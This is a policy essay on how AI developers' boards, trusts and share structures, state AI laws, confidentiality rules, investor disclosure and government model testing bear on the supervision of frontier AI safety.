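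The Federal Reserve wrote its guidance partly in response to a complaint that supervisors were burdening boards with too much procedural detail. Officials had asked directors to review or approve a growing number of policies and reports. When the Federal Reserve proposed the guidance in 2017, it accepted that boards spent a lot of time on matters outside their core responsibilities, and that the volume and complexity of information could overwhelm them. Under a change it made in 2021, examiners send most of their criticisms to senior managers, and the board receives those that concern its own work or that managers have failed to fix.

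The duty of oversight can add to the volume of papers that directors must read. A cautious lawyer has good reason to include another report, so that nobody can later say the company withheld it. If a warning about unmonitored tests is on page 412 of a 600-page file, the directors have legally received it but probably haven't understood it. Approving routine documents also leaves directors less time for the few decisions that only a board can make, such as whether to delay a valuable model.

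Supporters of supervision can reply that, according to shareholders, the directors of Blue Bell and Boeing heard too little about safety. Boards also partly choose how much paperwork they receive, since the Federal Reserve expects directors to tell managers what information they want. A safety committee could ask for one page on each serious finding, listing the person responsible, the deadline and any disagreement among staff.

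An AI supervisor should send routine criticisms to managers and serious ones directly to the committee, along with a short list of overdue corrections. It should not copy the Federal Reserve's change entirely, because that change relies on managers to pass bad news to the board. Large banks have established risk departments and supervisors who come back to check, but most AI developers have neither. Some of the most important findings will also be about senior managers' own decisions.

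## Who controls the board

Directors who hold back a valuable model may lose their seats to people who would have released it. A safety committee's independence therefore depends on who can elect and remove directors, which differs widely among developers. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and a charity chooses all of OpenAI's. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and SpaceX, while Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, a much larger company.

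### Anthropic's trust and the share offering

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people without a financial stake in the company would choose much of its board. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors and was to gain more seats as time passed or the company raised money. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement of 14 April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board.

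By October the trust had lost that majority because one of its four seats was vacant, leaving its appointees with three of the six filled seats. The pseudonymous loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the others without his support.

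The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing a new trustee, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it also gave its founders more power over the board. Preferred shareholders had previously elected one director. The founders can now decide who fills that seat as well as the two that common shareholders used to fill. The new structure, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes, has five classes of shares:

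| Class | Holders | General shareholder votes | Trust's four board seats | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% | None | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% | None | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | None | Elects and removes these directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | Can decide a dispute over one seat | No |
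| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | None | Yes |

Public shareholders can decide the vote for a board seat outside the trust's control only when the founders are divided. Suppose investors who dislike the cost of safety work try to replace Amodei, who holds one of these three seats. Their candidate wins 90% of the Class A votes, which is 44.9% of the total. Amodei gets the other 5.0% and the founders' 50.1% Class F share, so he keeps his seat with 55.1%. Four of the seven founders are enough to direct the Class F share. If fewer than four agree, it is divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), and Amodei would lose by 90% to 10%.

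The founders' 50.1% does not count when the trust elects its four directors, but the trust fully controls only three of those four seats. If it appoints someone to the fourth, "designated" seat, or removes that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. In a serious dispute, the trust would control three seats and the founders three, and employees could decide who holds the seventh.

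Nasdaq's independence rules offer less protection at Anthropic than at most listed companies. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" because its founders hold over half of the general vote. Such companies must have an independent audit committee, but they don't need a mostly independent board or an independent nominating committee. Managers who opposed a safety committee's recommendation to delay a model could therefore sit on the nominating committee and influence who joined the board next.

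The trust is also vulnerable to changes in its terms. Before the offering, a large enough majority of investors could end it (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can now overrule it. They may care more about the company's mission than outside investors do, but the trust was supposed to be a check on them too. The trust could become more powerful as founders leave, because the founders' share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the company for 90 days, while the trust's share does not expire.

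A supervisor could demand very little from the trust. California's and New York's laws impose duties on developers, and the trust does not develop models. Officials could ask Anthropic what the trustees had read and whether the nominating committee had ever refused one of their choices, but neither law expressly requires the company to answer. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical forum post from before the offering, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. The public, which the trust is meant to serve, has no comparable right.

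### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, elects all the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can remove any of them. It owned about 26% of the company after the October 2025 restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft did. Its control comes from special voting rights, so it does not weaken when the company sells more shares. The foundation's directors choose their own successors.

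The overlap between the two boards limits the value of this control. If the safety committee blocked a release, most of the directors best placed to replace its members would also have to answer for the company's lost revenue. But replacing members after such a decision would invite questions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Because the foundation that controls the company is a charity, they can investigate it directly, which no official can readily do with Anthropic's trust.

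The foundation cannot change its agreements with the attorneys general on its own, but it could ask them for easier terms. An expert interviewed by Fortune predicted that OpenAI might do so if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The attorneys general would then have to decide whether to resist a company that employs thousands of people in California, and an attorney general elected later might be more willing to compromise.

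### Founders and parent companies

At Meta, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. In 2025 the company had about 2.2 billion Class A shares and 340 million Class B shares. Mark Zuckerberg controlled nearly all of the Class B shares, which gave him about 61% of the votes, although he owned only about 13% of the company. He can elect or remove directors, and other shareholders cannot change this arrangement without him. Only a supermajority of the board can dismiss members of Meta's privacy committee, but they still need his votes to stay on the board at the next annual election.

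Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX. According to Federal Communications Commission filings from earlier this decade, he held about 79% of the votes and roughly 42% of the equity. The company has since merged with xAI and issued more shares, but his voting share would have to fall by almost 30 percentage points before he lost his majority. Because SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, shareholders who cannot outvote Musk will also find it hard to sue the directors he chooses.

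Supervisors can question both men as chief executives, but the laws on frontier AI place no duties on them as shareholders. Securities law requires a listed company to report a director's departure within four business days and, if the director resigned over a disagreement, to describe the dispute. A supervisor could ask private developers for the same notice whenever someone leaves a safety committee.

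The board of Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, has final authority over the AI unit. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Alphabet's managers can reorganise the unit or replace its head. DeepMind's founders tried for years to negotiate more legal independence after Google bought the company in 2014, and Google ended those talks in 2021. Google had also agreed to create an ethics board for DeepMind, but never disclosed who was on it.

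A written promise of independence may not settle who controls a board. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the company's social mission. Twenty-five years later, a new parent company introduced term limits that forced out the board's chair. A supervisor of an AI unit should therefore ask who could abolish the unit's safety committee, and have that person confirm in writing that they will not do so without notice.

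### Which company the law binds

A group of companies can train a model in one subsidiary, sell it through another and make the important decisions in the parent company. New York's RAISE Act places its duties on the "person" that trained the model, but counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold. The act defines an affiliate as a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries.

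Suppose a retailer with $50 billion in revenue owns an AI laboratory that earns $20 million. The laboratory is a large developer, with the duties that follow, because the retailer's revenue is counted with its own. That alone does not make the retailer a developer. If the retailer's board cut the laboratory's budget and left no money for the tests in the framework, the laboratory would be the attorney general's obvious target. The act's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so the attorney general could argue that the two companies trained the model together, but no court has considered this argument.

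The rule on affiliates can also connect companies that have nothing in common except an owner. An individual is a person under the act, so if one founder controls an AI start-up and a large car maker, the car maker's revenue should count towards the start-up's threshold. But the act does not define control. A founder with 20% of a company's votes might control it in practice, while a cloud provider that owned 40% of a start-up in non-voting shares might not. New York's office could reduce this uncertainty by issuing a rule.

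Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under their own name. A parent that sells its subsidiary's model under the parent's brand can therefore be the provider. Which entity is the provider could also change the maximum fine, which is 3% of the provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a subsidiary with €200 million in turnover, 3% is €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. If its group had €300 billion in turnover and the European Commission could count all of it, the maximum would be €9 billion. The Commission often holds parents responsible for their subsidiaries in competition cases, and would probably try to do the same here.

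OpenAI has divided its Californian and European duties between two subsidiaries, and the foundation sits above both. A supervisor could ask for a chart showing which entity trains, sells and can stop each model. It could also ask the ultimate parent company to co-sign the safety framework, which would make it harder for the parent to claim later that only its subsidiary had made the promises.

### Ownership disclosure in New York

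From 1 January 2027, large developers must identify some of their owners in the disclosure statements they file in New York. If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, it must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer, or one with a publicly traded parent, lists only owners of 50% or more.

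The difference affects Anthropic, which became a public company six weeks before the rule takes effect. Amazon owned 14.6% of its stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, according to Zinner. Anthropic would have had to list both as a private company, but now it doesn't have to list either. It might have to list the founders' company if the state treats 50.1% of the votes as an "interest", which the act does not define. It probably would not have to list the trust under any reading of the act, although the trust elects most of the directors.

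OpenAI, as a private company, should have to list both Microsoft and the foundation in its disclosure statement. A subsidiary of Alphabet could name only Alphabet, without mentioning Page or Brin. New York should instead ask who can elect, remove or block directors, and under what conditions. Its office may have the authority to do so, because the statement must contain all the information the office requires. Vivek Mohan of the law firm Gibson Dunn expects the Department of Financial Services to bring a "supervisory mindset" close to a bank regulator's, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The department already vets anyone who wants to take control of an insurer in the state, and presumes control at 10% of the voting shares. The RAISE Act gives it no similar power to reject an AI developer's owner.

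Under the RAISE Act's "loss of equity" section, a fall in the value of equity does not count as property damage. The section does not regulate ownership or take shares from anyone. If a model caused $200 million of damage to a hospital group and the group's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $200 million would count towards the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. Without this section, almost any embarrassing incident at a large listed company could reach that threshold. The section applies only to the RAISE Act, so it does not prevent shareholders from suing over the lost $5 billion under other laws.

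### Whether a mission can replace a supervisor

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as providing "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". If it does, the trust already does part of a government supervisor's job, with better access to the company than officials are likely to get. Sceptics doubt that any body inside a company can stay independent when a lot of money is at stake.

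The best-known test of board control came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had full legal authority to do this but explained little. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested around $13 billion in OpenAI and offered them jobs. Many employees were also about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

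The episode is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, the board had the right to remove the chief executive but could not make its decision last. A supervisor could have heard the directors' evidence in confidence and, if convinced, backed them with an order that employees and investors could not overturn by threatening to leave.

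Anthropic's designated seat makes the role employees played in 2023 relevant again. Its staff may care more about safety than other companies' employees, but many own shares they can now sell on Nasdaq. If trustees wanted to install a director who would slow down a profitable model, employees whose savings depended on that model might hold the deciding votes.

Later events at OpenAI support the case for outside enforcement. In December 2024 the company proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the agreements they reached in October strengthened the safety committee. In May 2026 the committee's chair described two formal requests it had made for delay, which suggest that an internal body can influence releases. But OpenAI might not have kept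 the nonprofit in control without pressure from officials, who had a legal basis for intervening only because OpenAI began as a charity.

The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, which did its business some harm. In the same period, it dropped its promise to pause if risks became unacceptable. Executives appear to have led both decisions, so we can learn little about the trust from either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It can advise the company and replace directors, but it cannot order the company to repeat a weak test.

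The trustees' backgrounds also limit what they can check. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls for trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields. The four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to good governance in general rather than to AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who was one of the first trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

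Commercial pressure on Anthropic is likely to grow. It kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, and $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the year after September 2026. Some suppliers can decide when it receives financing or what happens if it misses a payment, although Zinner points out that this does not show they have used those rights to pressure the company. Public investors have almost no votes, but they can sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because the company has to balance their returns against its mission. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

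The case for outside enforcement is therefore stronger, though a mission can still help. Trustees and nonprofit directors may object to something that no statute prohibits, and officials who hear about the objection can investigate. New York could make such investigations more likely by requiring developers to report within a few days whenever someone removes a member of the safety committee, rejects a trustee's choice of director or changes who elects the board. The state would have to rely on its own supervision at Meta and Google, where no separate body can choose directors for the sake of safety.

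## Keeping secrets while telling the supervisor

To judge whether a developer manages its risks well, officials may need to examine an unreleased model, unfixed security flaws, or a lawyer's opinion that the company has broken the law. Developers have good reason to guard such information. Thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards, rivals could copy a research method, and people suing the company could use the lawyer's opinion against it. A company that doubts officials can keep secrets will tell them as little as the law allows.

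### Matching access to the damage from a leak

A supervisor rarely needs its own copy of everything it examines. It needs to see the evidence the company's safety staff relied on, in more detail when more depends on it. The following table ranks a developer's secrets roughly by how much a leak would harm the public. Legal advice comes last because leaking it mostly hurts the company.

| Material | Damage from a leak | Suitable access |
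|---|---|---|
| Organisation charts, approval records, full safety framework | Mostly embarrassment | A complete copy, filed with the supervisor |
| Incident reports and risk assessments | Outsiders learn some details of the company's systems | A confidential summary, with the underlying records available on request |
| Unreleased capabilities and forecasts of progress | Rivals change their plans, and insiders can trade on the news | Reading on a system the company controls; officials keep notes of their conclusions |
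| Unfixed security flaws and ways around safeguards | Attackers can use them immediately | Prompt notice that the flaw exists, and a demonstration on company premises |
| Model weights | Thieves can run the model, and nobody can take it back | Tests on the company's machines; no copy leaves |
| Legal advice | Opponents in court may obtain it | The facts in a separate document; the advice itself only where a law protects it |

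If staff discover a phrase that gets a model past its biological-weapons classifier, the company can tell the supervisor the same day that a working bypass exists, which models it affects, how many people know it and when a fix is due. An official who doubts this account can watch a demonstration at the company's office. Emailing the phrase would put it on another set of servers and teach the official little more.

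Some secrets become less sensitive with time. A company can file the details of a bypass once the fix works, and a forecast matters less once the model is on sale. Stolen weights, however, remain dangerous for years. Training algorithms are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but a safety supervisor would seldom need them. Officials might need to see the training data if they suspected someone had tampered with it.

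### Redaction and retention

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the documents it must publish, such as its framework and transparency reports. The redactions must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. New York's act allows redactions for the same reasons. In both states, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

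Developers may not redact information simply to avoid embarrassment. A developer could redact the steps of a test involving pathogens, but it would struggle to justify hiding that staff had finished the test late. However, no official checks the redactions before publication, and neither statute expressly entitles the state office to see the redacted text. An attorney general could seek it in an investigation or lawsuit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original New York law would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted safety plan. The new office could restore some of this access by rule, because the New York State Legislature let it consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The redaction rules cover only what developers publish to comply with the law, so they probably did not apply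 to the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's reviews.

The statutes do not specify when the five years begin. The safest reading is that each published version has its own five-year period, and the company must keep the material longer if a lawsuit or investigation is under way. The archive will contain everything the company considered too dangerous to publish, so the company should keep it offline and record everyone who opens it.

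Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. A developer has no express right to redact a confidential filing, although it can decide how much detail to put in a summary. Martinez also sees a conflict with non-disclosure agreements, because developers often use other companies' confidential information to build and test models. SB 53 protects "the frontier developer's trade secrets", which does not clearly include a supplier's, and a private contract is not a federal or state law. Developers should therefore include a clause in these contracts allowing disclosure to regulators.

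### Who else can read a filing

California exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and protected employees' reports from its public-records law. New York exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use, but its exemption mistakenly refers to assessments under section 1421 of the act, while developers file their summaries under section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are public. The office could answer that the legislature's intent is obvious, and that the state's general exemption for trade secrets would protect much of the content anyway.

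An exemption stops the public from forcing a release, but it does not by itself defeat a subpoena in a lawsuit, and other officials may still receive the document. California can pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must first "strongly" consider the risks to trade secrets and security. New York can send incident reports and risk summaries to any other government body, and "may" consider those risks. Once a federal agency receives a report, federal disclosure law applies, and New York's exemption cannot bind the agency.

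The exemptions also name particular documents, and neither state's list includes a developer's answer to a follow-up question or its slides from a voluntary meeting. The developer should mark such material as confidential, explain why, and ask the office in advance how it will handle the material. Otherwise, information the developer volunteers may get less protection than information the law requires.

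California will publish anonymised reports on incidents every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few companies at the frontier, since one unusual detail could identify the developer. Officials may have to describe types of failure rather than individual events.

European officials work under stricter limits. Under the AI Act, they must request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The EU's law on public access to documents has exceptions for commercial interests, legal advice and inspections, although an overriding public interest in disclosure can outweigh them.

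### What banking law protects

American banks have two protections that make candour with supervisors less risky. The first is the rule on confidential supervisory information, which covers examination reports, ratings and other material that supervisors prepare. The agency owns this material even when the bank holds a copy. The bank can show it to its directors and staff, and under certain conditions to outside lawyers and auditors, but needs the agency's permission to show anyone else. The second is an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for records of bank examinations. A bank's ordinary business records do not become secret just because an examiner has read them, so people suing a bank can still ask for its loan files.

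SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no equivalent to banking's secrecy rules. They restrict how officials handle certain reports, but a developer can publish a supervisor's letter, or only the favorable parts of it. This freedom has some value because it lets companies object publicly to an unreasonable official and helps outsiders judge how well the supervisor works. Secrecy in banking can hide a lenient supervisor as well as a weak bank. A better rule for AI would bar both sides from releasing dangerous technical details, but let either publish the supervisor's criticisms once the company had fixed the problem.

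The other protection concerns attorney–client privilege, which lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. A client who voluntarily shows the advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege against everyone. But since 2006, a federal statute has allowed people to give privileged information to a bank supervisor without losing the privilege against anyone else. An examiner can read a lawyer's memo warning that a bank has broken the law, and the bank's shareholders still cannot demand it.

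SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no clause on privilege. The EU's AI Act protects trade secrets and source code, but it also has no rule preserving privilege in other courts. Illinois followed California's model, so its law may not go further. Congress has extended protection of privilege beyond banks, in a 2022 law that covers reports of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. A legislature could add a similar sentence to an AI law.

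Read literally, the federal banking statute might already protect an AI developer's filing in New York. It covers "any person" who submits "any information" to a state bank supervisor in the course of the supervisor's supervisory or regulatory work, and New York's new AI office is part of the department that supervises the state's banks. But a court might well hold that Congress meant the statute only for banks, so no company should risk an important memo on the literal reading until a court has ruled on it.

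### What a developer's lawyers can do

Suppose a law firm investigates an incident and advises the company in a memo that it probably broke its own framework. A California official asks for the memo. If the company hands it over voluntarily, shareholders suing the directors may also obtain it. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to preserve privilege in documents shared with the government, even under a confidentiality agreement. Other courts have been more flexible, but a company cannot choose in advance where it will be sued.

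The best precaution is to separate facts from advice on the first day, because privilege protects what a client and lawyer tell each other but not the underlying facts. Engineers can write a chronology of what the model did, who noticed and when managers heard, while lawyers assess the consequences in a separate document. The company then gives the supervisor the chronology and the logs and keeps the legal assessment. Reading the assessment aloud to the supervisor can forfeit its protection, just as handing it over can. In 2017 a federal court in Florida held that lawyers had given up protection for their interview notes by summarising them orally for the SEC.

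If an official insists on the advice itself, the company should ask for a written demand that cites a legal power, and should record its objection. Courts are more forgiving when the law compelled a disclosure. California's office has little power to compel, so most of its requests will be voluntary, and a company will find it harder to argue that it was compelled. Stronger supervisory powers could, in this respect, make it safer for a company to cooperate.

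In competition cases, the European Commission recognises legal privilege only for independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area (EEA). If it took the same approach under the AI Act, it could demand an email from an in-house lawyer in San Francisco, and the developer might then have to argue in an American court that the email is still privileged. Independent EEA-qualified lawyers should therefore write the most sensitive advice on complying with EU law.

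Lawyers can also claim privilege too broadly. Copying a lawyer on an email about a failed safety test does not make the test result privileged, and an official who keeps seeing such claims will start to doubt the other documents in the file.

### When investors have to know

A listed company's investors may also be entitled to facts that a supervisor wants to keep secret. Under American law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies must file regular reports, disclose certain events promptly and avoid half-truths, but they don't have to announce every material fact immediately. The rules are strictest when a company sells new shares, because buyers can sue if the prospectus misleads them by leaving something out.

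Anthropic faced this in November 2026. Its voluntary safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. The company meets it if it has a model that could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, with one year bringing two years' improvement at the baseline rate. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

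*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares how successive filings treated the subject. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later.

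Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so readers interested in safety had to look for the news in a financial document. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists the new safety text of 2 November after the quarter's revenue, the operating loss and $895.4 billion of computing commitments. In a system card (a report on a new model) dated 9 November, Anthropic also wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole.

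Investors received a conclusion with little evidence. The conclusion rests partly on future models, but the filing does not name them, estimate how much they will speed up research or give a date. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. The published evidence may be enough for an investor deciding whether to buy shares, but a supervisor would need the forecasts. No official had confirmed the conclusion either, and Anthropic had to state on the cover of its original filing that no regulator had judged the prospectus's accuracy.

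SB 53 did not clearly entitle California's office to the forecasts either. Faster research is not itself a catastrophic risk under the law, so it matters only if the company's assessment connects it to one, such as a loss of control. A quarterly summary could also arrive weeks after the filing. Investors may therefore have learned about the threshold before any supervisor did. New York's office could prevent this by requiring developers to notify it on the day they decide they have crossed one of their own thresholds.

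Suppose officials had asked Anthropic to keep quiet because the news might encourage foreign spies. A state office's request would not have excused a misleading prospectus, but Anthropic could have negotiated less revealing wording or postponed the sale. Banks face a similar conflict and usually disclose the facts while keeping the supervisor's opinion secret. If examiners criticise a bank's loans, the bank reports its losses but not the examiners' rating. A developer could likewise announce that it had delayed a product for safety reasons without publishing the official's letter. But no AI law makes the letter secret, so the developer might have to reveal its contents if they were material and silence would mislead investors.

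Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The US attorney general can authorise a delay by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The theft of a developer's model weights would probably fall under this rule, but a jump in capability would not. State offices and the EU's AI Office cannot grant the delay themselves.

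The company's safety staff and securities lawyers need to compare what they tell different audiences. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53* advises developers to check investor materials against internal risk assessments, because the state's ban on misleading statements applies to investor materials too. It also recommends keeping a record that links each public statement to the documents behind it. In Anthropic's case, such a record would explain why the company gave different answers in the system card and the filing, a day apart.

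### Protecting secrets from thieves

Wills warns that a supervisor's systems must withstand both accidental leaks and targeted attacks. Bank supervision shows this is difficult. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that hackers had broken into its email and reached highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The hackers had reportedly read about 150,000 messages over more than a year. Some large banks stopped sending the agency certain information electronically. A breach at an AI supervisor could be worse, because it might expose several developers' unfixed flaws at once.

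The usual reply is that officials can inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises. They would run tests on its machines and take away only their notes, so there would be no second copy of the weights. They would not need a permanent office there, since they could read less sensitive files remotely and visit for detailed examinations. Inspecting on site removes much of the risk that worries Wills, though visitors can still misuse their access and a developer's own network may be insecure.

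When officials work on site, the company has more control over the inspection. It can see which files they open and guess what they suspect, or give them a test system that differs from the one in daily use. Officials should be able to choose files at random and speak to staff without managers in the room. The company may ask them to remove details that would help an attacker from their notes, but the supervisor should make the final decision. Neither state's office has an express right of entry, so this arrangement would depend on the company's consent.

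Officials can also check whether evidence they leave behind has been changed. A program can compute a hash, a short string of characters, from a file of any size, and changing a single number in the file produces a different hash. If officials record the hash of a model's weights, they can later check whether the company released the model they tested, without ever holding the model. Hashes can also show whether anyone has edited a log since the inspection, but they cannot detect earlier changes.

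## Release decisions and corrective orders

Officials need a chance to act when they learn that a model is dangerous, and most laws and agreements provide it at or near public release. By then, the company may have been using the model internally for months, and its staff have already made many of the important decisions.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco finishes training a model on 1 March 2027. The developer has signed the EU code and takes part in voluntary government testing in the United States and Britain. Companies divide this work differently, so the job titles below are just one sensible arrangement.

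| Date | Decision | Who decides | Evidence | Where government can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | May staff use the model? | Head of research, after a challenge from the risk officer | A few days of automated tests | The EU's AI Office has notice that the model exists |
| 15 March | May agents run on it unsupervised, with access to code and the internet? | Risk officer and head of security | Two weeks of logs, and attacks on the monitors | State offices may learn of problems from a quarterly summary or an incident report |
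| 1 June | Which version is the release candidate? | Head of research | Full safety tests | American and British testers examine it by agreement |
| 1 July | May trusted partners use it? | Chief executive and risk officer | The company's risk assessment and the testers' findings | Federal officials help choose the partners |
| 15 July | May the public use it? | Chief executive, unless the board's safety committee objects | Final risk report and partners' experience | The AI Office receives the company's report on the model |
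| After release | Should the company restrict or withdraw it? | Chief executive or safety committee | Incidents and misuse | The European Commission can demand changes or withdrawal |

The company has the least evidence when it makes the first decision, although the model may soon have access to the company's own code. By July the company knows far more, but it has promised dates to customers and reserved computing power for them, so refusing release would be more disruptive. No government tester examines the model until three months after staff start using it.

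### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute works in much the same way, and the two bodies jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. Neither body is a regulator, and the developer decides what to do about the findings they report to it.

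Such tests can find real problems. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Those were software flaws, but if testers found that a model was too good at designing pathogens, the company might need weeks to build safeguards and would have to be willing to build them.

Government tests also carry risks. The incident that the British institute reported in August 2026 arose in its own testing, so government testers need the same checks on their networks as developers.

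### The voluntary federal framework

President Trump added another route with Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order requires federal agencies to measure models' hacking abilities through a classified process and decide when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency makes the designation after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

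Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer less. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerously good at biology but mediocre at hacking might never qualify. Because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model has crossed it, whereas the EU's criteria are public.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing. Conner also asks whether developers that take part may still share models with foreign governments. If they may not, the British institute could lose its early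 access to American models.

Secrecy also favours large companies, because a developer that has not read the rules cannot plan its tests around them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview of the framework. A coalition from the left and right wants the White House to publish it.

The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that the order's review windows and trusted-partner tier could become requirements in practice. That seems likely, since few companies would want to explain why they had declined a free government test if an accident followed.

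### Mandatory review in the Senate

On 29 September, the day the six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), and one objection is enough to defeat such a request.

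*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that day that talks on a bipartisan bill had stalled too. Negotiators had debated letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A week after Cruz's objection, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed her own principles, which included a federal role in testing.

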